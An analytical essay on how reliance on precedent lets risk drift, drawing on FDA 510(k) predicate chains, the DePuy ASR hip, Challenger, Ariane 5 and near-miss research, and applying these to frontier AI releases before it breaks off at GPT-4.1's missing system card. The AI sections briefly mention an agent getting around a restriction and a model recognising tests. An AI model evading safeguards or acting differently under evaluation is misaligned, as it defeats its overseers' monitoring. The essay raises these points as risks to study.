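In 510(k) clearance, unlike premarket approval, the FDA compares a new device with an earlier one, the predicate, and relies in part on its earlier finding that the predicate was reasonably safe. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review the FDA had requested, reported that this finding often did not exist. It found that the panels that sorted existing devices into classes after 1976 looked at types of device and never assessed the safety of individual products. In 1990 Congress let manufacturers cite devices from after 1976 as predicates. A manufacturer could therefore cite a device that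 the FDA had cleared because it resembled another, and so on back to a product that nobody had evaluated.

The committee also found that the FDA judged nearly all devices with new technological features to be equivalent. The FDA still applies the test broadly. Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026) found that over half of the breakthrough-designated devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 came through 510(k).

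### The ancestry of the DePuy ASR hip

In a total hip replacement, a ball on a stem in the thigh bone turns inside a cup fixed to the pelvis. DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, made both the ball and the cup of its Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) from a cobalt-chrome alloy. As they rubbed together, they could shed fine metal particles into the surrounding tissue and the blood.

The FDA first cleared the ASR total hip in August 2005. In its application, transcribed by the consultancy Innolitics in *DEPUY ASR MODULAR ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM*, DePuy listed as predicates its own Pinnacle metal-on-metal cups, a metal-on-metal hip by Wright Medical, and some older DePuy heads and connecting sleeves. DePuy cited similarities in design, material and intended use, and provided no clinical data.

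In 2008 DePuy applied to add larger sizes under the name ASR XL. The new heads were 57 to 63 mm in diameter, compared with 39 to 55 mm for the 2005 heads. The application (Innolitics, *DEPUY ASR XL MODULAR ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM (K080991)*) listed seven predicates, including the 2005 ASR. DePuy wrote that "a modification is simply being made to add additional cup sizes" and that the device raised no new issues of safety or effectiveness. It again supplied no clinical data, and the FDA cleared the device on 2 July.

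*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) uses FDA documents to trace the ASR XL's chain of predicates back more than five decades through 95 devices, including 52 different cup components. *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quotes the researchers' account that the chain ended at three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Manufacturers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because surgeons had to replace them much more often than other hips. The ASR XL's surface, metal-on-metal joint and head size each resembled a feature of an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined them.

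Registries that follow patients after surgery found the problem. According to *The 510(k) Ancestry*, the first Australian report of a high rate of repeat surgery with the ASR XL came in September 2008, two months after the clearance. A timeline in *Framing the failure of medical implants* puts the first Australian warning about the ASR in 2007, which would mean evidence against the product line existed before the FDA cleared the larger sizes. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients had needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements.

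A five-year rate published in 2010 must describe hips implanted around 2005, so the fault lay in the design that the 2008 application extended, not only in the larger sizes. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011), its record for the 68 mm cup, is consistent with this interpretation, since it lists device design as the cause and only 46 units on the market. The 2008 application correctly stated that little had changed, but nobody had established that the 2005 device was safe.

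DePuy withdrew the ASR XL in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and recalled it worldwide in August 2010. By then, about 93,000 patients had received one of the two forms of the ASR, according to *Living with a recalled implant*. By January 2013, when the first case was in court, the company faced nearly 10,000 lawsuits (RAPS, 2013).

Ardaugh and her co-authors think a clinical trial might have caught the fault, since the high rate was visible in the Australian registry after nine months. That would have depended on the trial's size, because a registry follows far more patients than most trials. The case is also atypical of 510(k). Metal-on-metal hips were Class III devices, which Congress had always intended for premarket approval, but a transitional rule let them use the easier 510(k) route for decades. As late as December 2012, 19 types of Class III device could still use it.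 The FDA closed the route to metal-on-metal total hips in 2016.

### Why chains of comparisons drift

Similarity is not transitive, so A can be similar to B, and B to C, without A being similar to C. The ASR's heads ranged from 39 mm to 63 mm in diameter, in steps of 2 mm. If a reviewer counts two heads as similar when their diameters differ by no more than 2 mm, every size is similar to the next, but the smallest and largest differ by 24 mm. In general, if each device may differ from its predicate by at most ε, the last device in a chain of n links may differ from the first by up to n × ε. The FDA sets no such general limit, and a device can change in many respects at once, so the total difference is hard to see.

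Safety would not decline along a chain of approvals if each device really were at least as safe as its predicate, because "at least as safe as" is transitive. Horty's a fortiori test is also transitive, as long as the list of factors stays fixed. But reviewers seldom have enough data to detect a small loss of safety. In practice they establish that a device is not noticeably worse than its predicate, and losses too small to notice can add up. Even if every judgment were correct, the last device would be guaranteed only to be at least as safe as the first, and the ASR's chain began with three discontinued hip implants.

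If one predicate has a large head and another has a metal-on-metal joint, neither is a precedent under the a fortiori test for a device with both. This is sensible because the two features may interact. The FDA is less strict and lets manufacturers combine features from several predicates in one device if the predicates have the same intended use, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on the Evaluation of 510(k) Substantial Equivalence*.

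Mistakes also spread when many manufacturers rely on the same few devices. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined the 11 meshes (nets that surgeons use to support weak tissue) from which more than 100 later devices descended. Two dated from before 1976, and six had no summary in the FDA's database, although the law requires one. The summaries for the other three mentioned laboratory tests without giving details. None of the 11 had public clinical data, including Mersilene Mesh, which had 183 descendants.

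### Recalled predicates

Lawyers stop citing a bad precedent once a court overrules it, but the 510(k) system has only a weak equivalent of overruling. A manufacturer may cite a voluntarily recalled device as a predicate unless the FDA or a court has ordered that device off the market. Connecticut Public (2023) describes a shoulder implant by Biomet that fractured more often than expected because of its design. Six of the implant's seven predicates had recalls of some kind, two of them before the FDA cleared the implant. Other manufacturers kept citing Biomet's device after its own most serious recall in 2017.

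Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, measured how common this is. They studied all 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. Class I recalls are for a high probability of grave harm or death. They could identify predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of those 127 (44.1%) had a predicate with a Class I recall. Of the 156 devices, 104 had served as predicates for 265 later ones. Compared with matched controls, devices whose predicates had Class I recalls were 6.4 times as likely to have one themselves (95% confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40).

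The 44.1% figure covers only devices that failed, so it does not mean that nearly half of all new devices have a recalled predicate. The comparison with matched controls is better evidence, but it cannot show that a flaw passed from one device to the next, because some kinds of device may simply be riskier. One critic told RAPS (2023) that a recall can result from unforeseen circumstances or from a later change to a product that was sound when the FDA cleared it, and that reviewers cannot know whether a predicate will be recalled in the future. This is a fair defence of the reviewers, but there is still reason to re-examine a device once its predicate has failed.

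Counting only Class I recalls also misses a lot. The FDA classified the recall of the 68 mm ASR cup as Class II, so a study with this design would have excluded it.

A larger study in the same issue of the journal covered more than 35,000 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023) reports that devices with three or more predicates under an ongoing recall were about 81% more likely to be recalled than devices with none. Manufacturers did not have to tell the FDA that a predicate was under recall. Devices that cited several predicates had more recalls, which supports the worry about untried combinations. Devices that cited newer predicates also had more recalls, and Alexander Everhart and his co-authors suggest this is because people understand the safety of recent devices less well.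 This evidence suggests that a precedent becomes more trustworthy as its record grows, even though an older predicate is likely to differ more from current technology.

### The defence of the 510(k) route

Most devices cleared through 510(k) are never recalled. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found recalls for 197 of 3,194 plastic surgery devices cleared between 2008 and 2023, or 6.2%, and only 11 of those were Class I. The Institute of Medicine's committee criticized the 510(k) process but did not believe unsafe devices had caused a public-health crisis. It thought long use in clinics gave some confidence even in devices that nobody had formally evaluated. But it also said the data on how devices perform after release were too poor to measure harm well.

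In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) followed 28,556 devices and found a higher hazard of recall among those with premarket approval than among those with 510(k) clearance. It was 2.7 times as high for recalls in general and 7.3 times as high for high-risk ones. Premarket approval is the stricter review and applies to the devices that are most dangerous to begin with, so these results do not show that stricter review makes devices less safe.

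Other counts show the opposite. *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices* cites figures for the 20 companies with the most recalls, where recalls came to 17.8% of 510(k) devices and 1.6% of devices with premarket approval. The denominators probably explain much of the disagreement. The 1.6% comes from dividing 121 recalls by 7,789 premarket approvals, many of which were probably supplements to existing approvals rather than new devices. Counting each supplement as a device lowers the calculated recall rate. Government auditors found 784 supplements and only 217 original applications between 2003 and 2007, according to *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*.

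Full review also has limits. Redberg, who wants randomised trials for high-risk implants, told UCSF (2013) that premarket approval does not always include them. According to RAPS, Maryam Mooghali of Yale and colleagues studied 193 high-risk devices with premarket approval. They found that most features of the devices and of their pre-approval studies had no significant association with later recalls, and concluded that monitoring after release is essential.

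The other argument for the route is that it is faster and cheaper. Many devices serve small numbers of patients, so large trials before release are often not feasible. In 1997 Congress told the FDA to ask for only the least burdensome evidence needed to decide whether a device is equivalent. Pinar Karaca-Mandic, senior author on the 35,000-device study, said that the route "energizes innovation and competition" and wanted to improve it rather than abolish it. Whether it helps innovation is unknown; the Institute of Medicine looked for data that would answer the question and found none.

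Repeating a full trial for a new size of an ordinary, well-understood product would be wasteful. This defence of approval by equivalence is much less convincing for a high-risk implant when the earlier devices it is compared to have no clinical evidence behind them.

### Predicates for AI-based devices

Software that reads scans or heart rhythms also reaches the US market mainly through 510(k). *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter et al., 2023) mapped the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third had an immediate predicate without AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the chain of predicates. A chain could start with software that measures an organ and end with software that looks for tumours in it, although errors in those two tasks harm patients in different ways.

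The pattern persisted in 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 141 different primary predicates for that year's AI devices, of which 50 did not use AI. Predicates shared by several of the year's devices had been cleared a median of 1.4 years before they were reused. In Everhart's data, newer predicates were associated with more recalls.

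Two devices that resemble the same predicate could still give one patient different results, so sharing a predicate does not make them interchangeable. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI tools that assess deposits in the heart's arteries, notes that clearance establishes equivalence to a predicate, not agreement between tools now on sale.

Few failures are known so far. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found recalls for 43 of 903 devices (4.8%), at a median of 1.2 years after authorisation, and Muehlematter's group thought that only a few recalls might have involved the AI itself. But recalls probably undercount AI errors, because a tumour that software missed may look like an ordinary oversight, whereas a loose hip implant causes pain. There is little other evidence. According to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI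 medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, a team led from MIT found that manufacturers had tested only three of 1,357 AI devices for whether they improve patients' health. That is a demanding standard, and a device can be accurate without having met it.

### Reforms up to 2026

The Institute of Medicine wanted Congress to replace 510(k) with a system that assesses safety directly. It argued that a process based on comparison with previously cleared devices could not evaluate safety, even if modified. Congress kept 510(k), and reforms since then have mostly concerned which predicates manufacturers choose and what evidence they supply.

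In 2018 the FDA considered publishing the names of devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old, to push manufacturers towards newer ones. The 35,000-device study later gave reason to doubt that approach, since older predicates were associated with fewer recalls. In draft guidance from 2023, the FDA put more weight on a predicate's record than on its age, recommending predicates without unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. A companion draft described when an application may need clinical data. Such guidance is not binding even when final, so a manufacturer can still legally cite a predicate with a poor record.

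AI software poses a further problem because manufacturers want to keep retraining it, and each significant change could require another application. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA authorise planned changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" stating what it intends to change, how it will test each change and what results it will accept. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. To guard against drift, the law allows another manufacturer to cite as a predicate only the version that the FDA reviewed, not one later changed under the plan.

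In 2026, the FDA announced plans to exempt more types of device from 510(k) (RAPS, *FDA to exempt five more unclassified devices from premarket notification*). Its priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year include AI and surgical robots (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Officials are also weighing rules for medical devices that use generative AI. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. Equivalence to a predicate is a poor test for such a device, since no earlier device did the same job.

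### How far the lessons apply to AI models

Drift is at least as likely with frontier models as with hip implants. Developers replace their models within months, so the earlier model in a comparison usually has a short record, and a long chain of comparisons can form in a few years. A model that writes code, browses the web and runs for hours without supervision has no precedent in three earlier models that each did only one of these things. A developer that discovers a serious flaw in one model has reason to re-examine every later model whose release relied on a comparison with it.

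AI developers could easily borrow the FDA's rule about planned changes. A developer could say in advance which updates a safety assessment covers, and compare each update with the version it fully assessed rather than with the latest one. This limits drift only if the assessed version was safe and the comparison covers the abilities that matter.

Other parts of the device system have no good counterpart in AI. 510(k) decisions depend heavily on intended use, but a general-purpose model has no single use, and people can use it for purposes its developer never considered. Engineers can measure an implant's alloy and diameter and have some idea of how these affect wear. Two AI models with the same architecture and size can differ greatly in what they can do, so technical similarity is weaker evidence of similar risk than it is for implants. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose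 AI has a similar test, but in most countries no outside agency checks a developer's choice of source model.

Joint registries exposed the problems with the ASR hip because they recorded how many patients had received each type of hip and how many needed another operation. AI developers can count their users, but not the people whose misuse goes undetected. Unless developers have published a model's weights, however, they can switch it off within hours, whereas a patient with a faulty hip needs surgery.

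The low recall rate is also less reassuring when applied to AI. A defective implant injures the people who have it, and regulators can stop its sale after the first few hundred cases. If a model could help someone start an epidemic, the harm from a single failure might outweigh the benefits of all the harmless releases before it, so an approval process that is right about 94% of the time would not be good enough.

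## Challenger and Ariane 5: what a record of successes shows

The studies of medical devices suggest that a precedent becomes more trustworthy as its record grows. How much more depends on what happened in the earlier cases and whether the next case is like them. NASA's space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a vehicle when Challenger broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Ten years later, the European rocket Ariane 5 failed on its first flight while running guidance software from its successful predecessor, Ariane 4.

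### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The shuttle launched with two solid-fuel boosters, which Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup for the first. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, found that one of these joints in the right booster had failed and let hot gas escape.

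Thiokol based the shuttle's booster joint on that of the Air Force's Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets ever built. But Titan's insulation kept most of the hot gas away from its O-rings, while the shuttle's O-rings had only putty to protect them and had to take the full pressure. Thiokol had predicted that pressure would close the shuttle's joint, but a 1977 test showed that it opened the joint slightly. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". NASA kept the design, and in 1982 it still cited Titan's success as justification. George Morefield, chief engineer at another contractor, wrote in 1984 that Titan had flown more than a thousand of its joints without a failure, but that he still thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail.

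Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings at all. When it did, they found reasons to continue:

| Date of flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inches | Nobody raised it at the next flight's readiness review |
| February 1984 | Gas eroded two primary O-rings | Thiokol calculated a maximum erosion of 0.090 inches and showed that a ring with a 0.095-inch cut still sealed |
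| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, gas got past primary O-rings and heated a secondary one | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary O-ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches; its backup lost 0.032 | Marshall imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it for every later flight |

The last of these losses was almost twice the calculated maximum. Marshall blamed a leak test that had used too little pressure to detect a bad seal, and raised the pressure. But the test itself blew holes in the putty that could let gas reach the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%.

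Reviewers focused on anomalies outside the "data base" of earlier flights. Once the shuttle had flown with one kind of damage, further damage of that kind no longer stood out, so each flight became a precedent for accepting the damage on the next. In the Commission's view, NASA and Thiokol accepted growing risks apparently because they "got away with it last time".

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, disputed this reasoning in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report. Officials had claimed a "safety factor of three" because erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in an experiment. Feynman compared this to a bridge. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the load it was built for, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked at all. Nobody understood what controlled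 the erosion, so officials could not say that it would stop at a third next time.

Feynman found similar reasoning about the shuttle's main engines, where turbine blades kept cracking. US aviation regulators counted a crack as a failure. NASA counted only a complete fracture, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman allowed that cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but the engines' clean record still depended partly on a changed definition of failure.

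### The night before the launch

Cold makes rubber slower to spring back into shape. In a 1985 bench test, an O-ring stayed in contact with the metal at 100°F and lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. On 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol recommended in writing against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature in the shuttle's record. Thiokol's managers then reversed the recommendation. According to the Commission, the officials who made the final decision did not know about the original advice or the engineers' continuing opposition.

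During that evening's discussions, managers looked at the temperatures of the flights with damaged O-rings, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. They left out the flights without damage, which would have shown that damage was more common at lower temperatures. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. These counts cover only the joints between booster segments, the kind that failed on Challenger. The nozzle joints were also damaged on many warm flights.

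The difference between cold and warm flights remains among the 15 flights made after NASA raised the leak-test pressure on the segment joints. All four cold flights were in this group and had damage in these joints, compared with two of the 11 warmer flights, so the higher pressure alone does not explain it. The evidence was in NASA's own records, but the managers missed it because they had picked the wrong source cases. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight.

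### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of these decisions, the normalization of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her account, the people who worked on the boosters analysed each new sign of trouble, found a reason to believe that the joint would hold, and recorded that reason through official procedures. Each time, their idea of what was normal widened, and they judged the next sign against it. They did not knowingly gamble with lives, and because each step was small, nobody had to make a decision that looked reckless at the time.

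Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, objected that Vaughan attributed the decision to culture when it was really an exercise of power, since managers overrode engineers who wanted to stop. The Commission's evidence partly supports this objection. Marshall engineers had protested about the joint since the 1970s. Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned in July 1985 of "a catastrophe of the highest order", and his colleague Robert Ebeling thought the company should stop shipping motors until it fixed the problem. Marshall also failed to tell senior officials about the launch constraint, although NASA's rules required it, so the managers did not simply follow procedure.

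But Boisjoly's memo also described flying "without fear of failure" as the position people had mistakenly accepted until then, which is close to Vaughan's account. The two explanations are compatible, since normalization explains well how damage became routine over four years, while power better explains why the engineers lost the argument on the last night.

NASA repeated the pattern with a different part of the shuttle. According to a summary from INFORMS, a society for operations research, foam debris regularly struck shuttles during ascent, and the missions still succeeded. In February 2003, Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because foam had damaged its left wing during launch, and all seven astronauts died.

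### The statistics of 24 safe flights

Suppose that every shuttle flight had the same unknown probability p of ending in disaster, and that the result of one flight did not affect another. The probability of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − p)^24. To find the 95% upper bound on p, set this equal to 0.05 and solve:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

If 11.7% of flights ended in disaster, a run of 24 safe ones would still happen one time in 20. At any higher rate, such a run would be rarer, so statisticians treat 11.7% as the highest rate reasonably compatible with the record. This is an upper bound, and the actual rate may be far lower. The rule of three approximates the bound as about 3/n after n trials without a failure, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

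Laplace's rule gives a single estimate instead of a bound. It assumes that, before the first trial, every failure rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely. After n trials without a failure, the probability that the next one fails is 1/(n + 2), which for the shuttle was 1 in 26, or 3.8%. The starting assumption is too pessimistic for a machine that engineers have already tested, because it implies a 50% chance of failure on the first flight.

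| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Rule of three | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – | 50% |
| 4 | 52.7% | 75% | 16.7% |
| 24 | 11.7% | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The 24 safe flights before the Challenger accident were little help in choosing between these estimates, because such a run was practically certain if the managers were right and still 79% likely if the engineers were. To support the managers' figure from flights alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 without a loss. The record of earlier solid-fuel rockets was more useful. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, and Feynman thought that great care might bring the rate for a mature rocket to just below 1 in 100. Shuttles eventually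 flew 135 times, and two were lost, or about one in 68 flights.

All these calculations assume that the trials are alike, but the shuttle flights differed in their leak test and in the weather. If only launches at 63°F or below count as relevant to a cold launch, the record shrinks to four flights and the bound rises to 52.7%. No earlier flight had launched at 31°F, so the bound for that temperature is 100%. Someone has to decide which flights to count before applying the formula, just as they have to choose the factors before applying the a fortiori test.

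The calculation also leaves out the eroded O-rings, since it counts every flight that returned safely as a success. Leaving out such problems can make a system look either safer or more dangerous than it is. A system may be safer after engineers understand and repair a minor fault, but the damage to the O-rings was evidence that the joint did not work as its designers believed.

### Ariane 5

Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, it veered off course, broke up and exploded, according to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the findings, reports that the flight was normal for 36 seconds, until both inertial reference systems failed at once. These units measure a rocket's position and movement, and the second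 was a backup for the first.

The software in Ariane 5's inertial reference units came from Ariane 4. A function for aligning the units kept running after lift-off, and the program converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that could hold only smaller values. On Ariane 4 the number had always fitted. Ariane 5 followed a different path and gained horizontal speed faster, so the number became too large and the conversion overflowed. BTW Media stresses that the overflow was only the trigger. The programmers had left that conversion unprotected, the engineers had kept a function from the old rocket, and nobody had tested the unit properly against the new trajectory.

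The backup could not help because it ran the same software and processed the same number. A second unit protects against random faults, such as a broken component, but not against a design error that both units share. The board, as quoted on doc.surf, criticised a "bias towards the mitigation of random failure". The failed unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data, and the computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

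The software had worked repeatedly on Ariane 4, and the record of those flights was accurate, with nothing concealed. But every flight had tested it with values from Ariane 4's trajectory, so even a thousand more would not have revealed the fault. The danger came from combining sound old software with a sound new rocket. The board found that Ariane 5's developers could have caught the problem by properly analysing and testing either the inertial units or the flight controls as a whole, as an extract on the website This Day in Aviation shows. To find the error, the engineers needed to ask which properties of Ariane 4's flights the software relied on, and whether Ariane 5 shared them.

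### Experiments on near misses

People may draw too much comfort from a near miss even when they have been told the risk. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked participants to rate the manager of a space mission. The manager's decisions were similar in each version, but the mission succeeded, failed or avoided failure only by luck. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and significantly higher in both cases than after a failure. The participants included NASA employees and contractors as well as students, so experience in the field did not remove the effect.

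A second set of experiments tested what people do after learning of a near miss. Participants received data about possible failures and then chose between a safer and a riskier course. Those who also read about earlier near misses chose the riskier course more often than those who did not. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the calculated probability of a failure from the risk people feel. The participants who read about near misses felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability.

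A near miss is still a trial without a disaster, so by Laplace's rule it should lower the estimated risk a little. Someone who then takes slightly more risk may be reasoning well. But that would not explain why people take more risk when their estimate stays the same.

The effect also depends on how people interpret the event. In settings that included hurricanes and oil drilling, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate later danger and take fewer precautions. If they see it as a disaster that almost happened, they take more. AIHA, an association for workplace health specialists, says the research is "unequivocal" that near misses reassure people more often than they alarm them. That is a strong conclusion to draw from work that comes largely from one group of researchers and relies heavily on written scenarios,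 in which a wrong choice has little consequence for participants.

Evidence from real organisations is more mixed. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) studied US airlines, which had become extremely safe. They found that airlines learned from near misses, but mainly from kinds that people already regarded as dangerous, and less from kinds with no history of causing accidents. This suggests that training and reporting systems can overcome the bias when the hazard is familiar, but that people may still mistake a new kind of warning sign for a success.

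### How far a safe record can reach

Engineers who assess self-driving cars have tried to calculate how much confidence a safe record justifies. In the United States there is about one death for every 92 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a company would have to drive about three times that distance, 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its self-driving car is no worse.

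In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how much longer a system with a safe record can run before the chance of an accident exceeds an accepted limit. They call this period the confidence horizon. It depends on the length of the record and on P, the assessor's confidence, before operation began, that the system had no dangerous faults. They assume as little as possible about what happens if there is a fault, and use the worst case consistent with the record.

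If the company wants a 95% chance of no accident, a P of 0.82 lets it run the system for about as long again as it already has, and a P of 0.92 lets it run the system for five times as long. To run it for a hundred times as long, the company needs a P of about 0.95 at the outset, so the record adds almost nothing. A safe record can therefore justify a gradual expansion, but a company can justify a huge one only if it already had good reason to trust the system.

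The horizon is measured in miles or trips, so it covers less calendar time as use grows. With P at 0.92, one safe year supports a horizon of five more years if the fleet stays the same size. If the company keeps adding cars at a steady rate, that safe year supports only about another year and a half.

The method works only if the vehicle and the way people use it stay the same. Past trips must also be a fair sample of future ones, so a summer's driving is weak evidence about winter. One accident destroys the confidence entirely. Nor are a thousand trips along the same road a thousand independent tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if an assessor doubts whether the tests are independent, a growing run of successes can eventually lower the confidence she should have, unless there is some chance that the system has no faults.

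IEC 61508, an international safety standard, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions, which rules out a new version of the software. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) argues that this is too strict, because small changes seldom make a system much less reliable. The paper lets an old record count if there is independent evidence that the new situation is no worse than the old one, and it assigns a probability to that claim.

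*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car moving from winter to summer driving. Difficult conditions make up 14% of situations in winter and 9% in summer, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. In that case, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off. With 200 summer scenarios complete, adding the 1,000 winter ones raises confidence that the car meets its target from 84.4% to only 89.9%.

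A very long record can even stop helping. In one of Salako and colleagues' examples, a company is 95% sure that a new city is no harder for its car than the old one. At first, more safe miles in the old city reduce the number of safe miles the company needs in the new one, but after roughly 500 million, further miles start to increase that number. By then the company has ruled out that the car is mediocre in both cities, so the worst remaining possibility is that it is nearly perfect in the old city and unsafe in the new one. This result is partly due to deliberately pessimistic assumptions, but the 5% doubt about whether the cities are comparable is the real weak point.

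In a later paper, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show how much a little doubt can matter. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that the chance of an accident per use is at most one in a billion, but that if they are wrong it could be one in a thousand. The upper bound on the risk is then

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

This is 10,000 times the risk the engineers claimed, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that they are mistaken. Proving a smaller risk for the case where they are right would make no practical difference. Accident-free use reduces the bound, but slowly. If engineers are 80% confident that the risk is at most 1 in 100,000, they need about 1,000 accident-free uses before they can believe it is even as low as 1 in 10,000.

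### What use by millions of people shows about an AI model

AI developers can collect trials far faster than NASA could. If a model has had 100 million conversations without a particular harm, and the developer would have noticed every case, the rule of three puts the rate below about 3 in 100 million. This is good evidence about common, visible harms, such as giving dangerously wrong answers to everyday medical questions. But that bound still allows up to 30 cases in the next billion conversations.

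Most of the 100 million conversations are irrelevant to rare disasters. Suppose that one in ten million involves someone who is seriously trying to build a biological weapon and has the skill to use the model's help. There are then only about ten real trials, and if all ten are safe, the upper bound on the rate of disaster per trial is still 26%. Detection matters just as much. If a developer notices only one case of misuse in ten, the true rate could be ten times the bound it calculates. This is one reason why the absence of known misuse after GPT-2's release was weak evidence.

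When a model's harms take time to appear, its record stays clean in the meantime. A model may write code with a security flaw that attackers find two years later. By then, its developer may have used that record to justify releasing several successors.

A new ability has no record. Millions of conversations with a model that could not find unknown software flaws include no trials of a model that can. The methods for changed systems do not fill this gap, because they need separate evidence that the new system is no worse than the old one, and a dangerous new ability is a reason to doubt that. Safety tests before release can supply some trials, though these differ from real use if the model can recognise a test.

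The old record may still support narrower claims. If a developer keeps the same filter against a common kind of fraud, and neither the fraud nor the model's part in it has changed, the filter's past performance is relevant to the new release. As with Ariane 5, the developer has to establish what the past success depended on. A filter that checks a model's answers may have worked because the model only produced text. It may miss harm done by a model that can also operate a computer.

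Gradual release, like gradual expansion of a fleet of cars, limits the damage while evidence accumulates. But usage can grow much faster than a fleet. If a safe year justifies confidence in five times that year's use, and annual conversations then rise tenfold, the developer reaches its confidence horizon after six months. Each substantially different model also starts a new record.

What developers count as a success matters too. Strigini (2025), in workshop slides, argues that "safe, surprise-free operation under strict monitoring" rightly reassures people. Everyone came home from the shuttle's 24 earlier flights, but those flights were full of surprises. If an AI agent gets around a restriction and happens to do no damage, its developer can record the event as a harmless session or as a failed safeguard, and only the second description gives anyone a reason to investigate. Developers could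 decide before a release which events of this kind would halt its expansion, and let someone outside the product team lift the halt. At Marshall, the same manager imposed the shuttle's launch constraint and waived it.

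## GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o: releases treated as small updates

Before a developer can rely on an old model's record, it must decide whether the new model differs enough to need its own. OpenAI made this decision twice in April 2025 and chose the shorter procedure both times. It released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it did not consider the model a frontier model. Less than two weeks later, it changed GPT-4o, which was already running in ChatGPT, in what it expected to be "a fairly subtle update", and it began withdrawing the change three days after the rollout finished.

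### GPT-4.1's missing system card

OpenAI launched the GPT-4.1 family on 14 April 2025, at first only for developers who build its models into their own software. It said the models beat some of its existing ones on certain tests, particularly in programming. OpenAI normally publishes a system card with a release, but a spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model, so there won't be a separate system card", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

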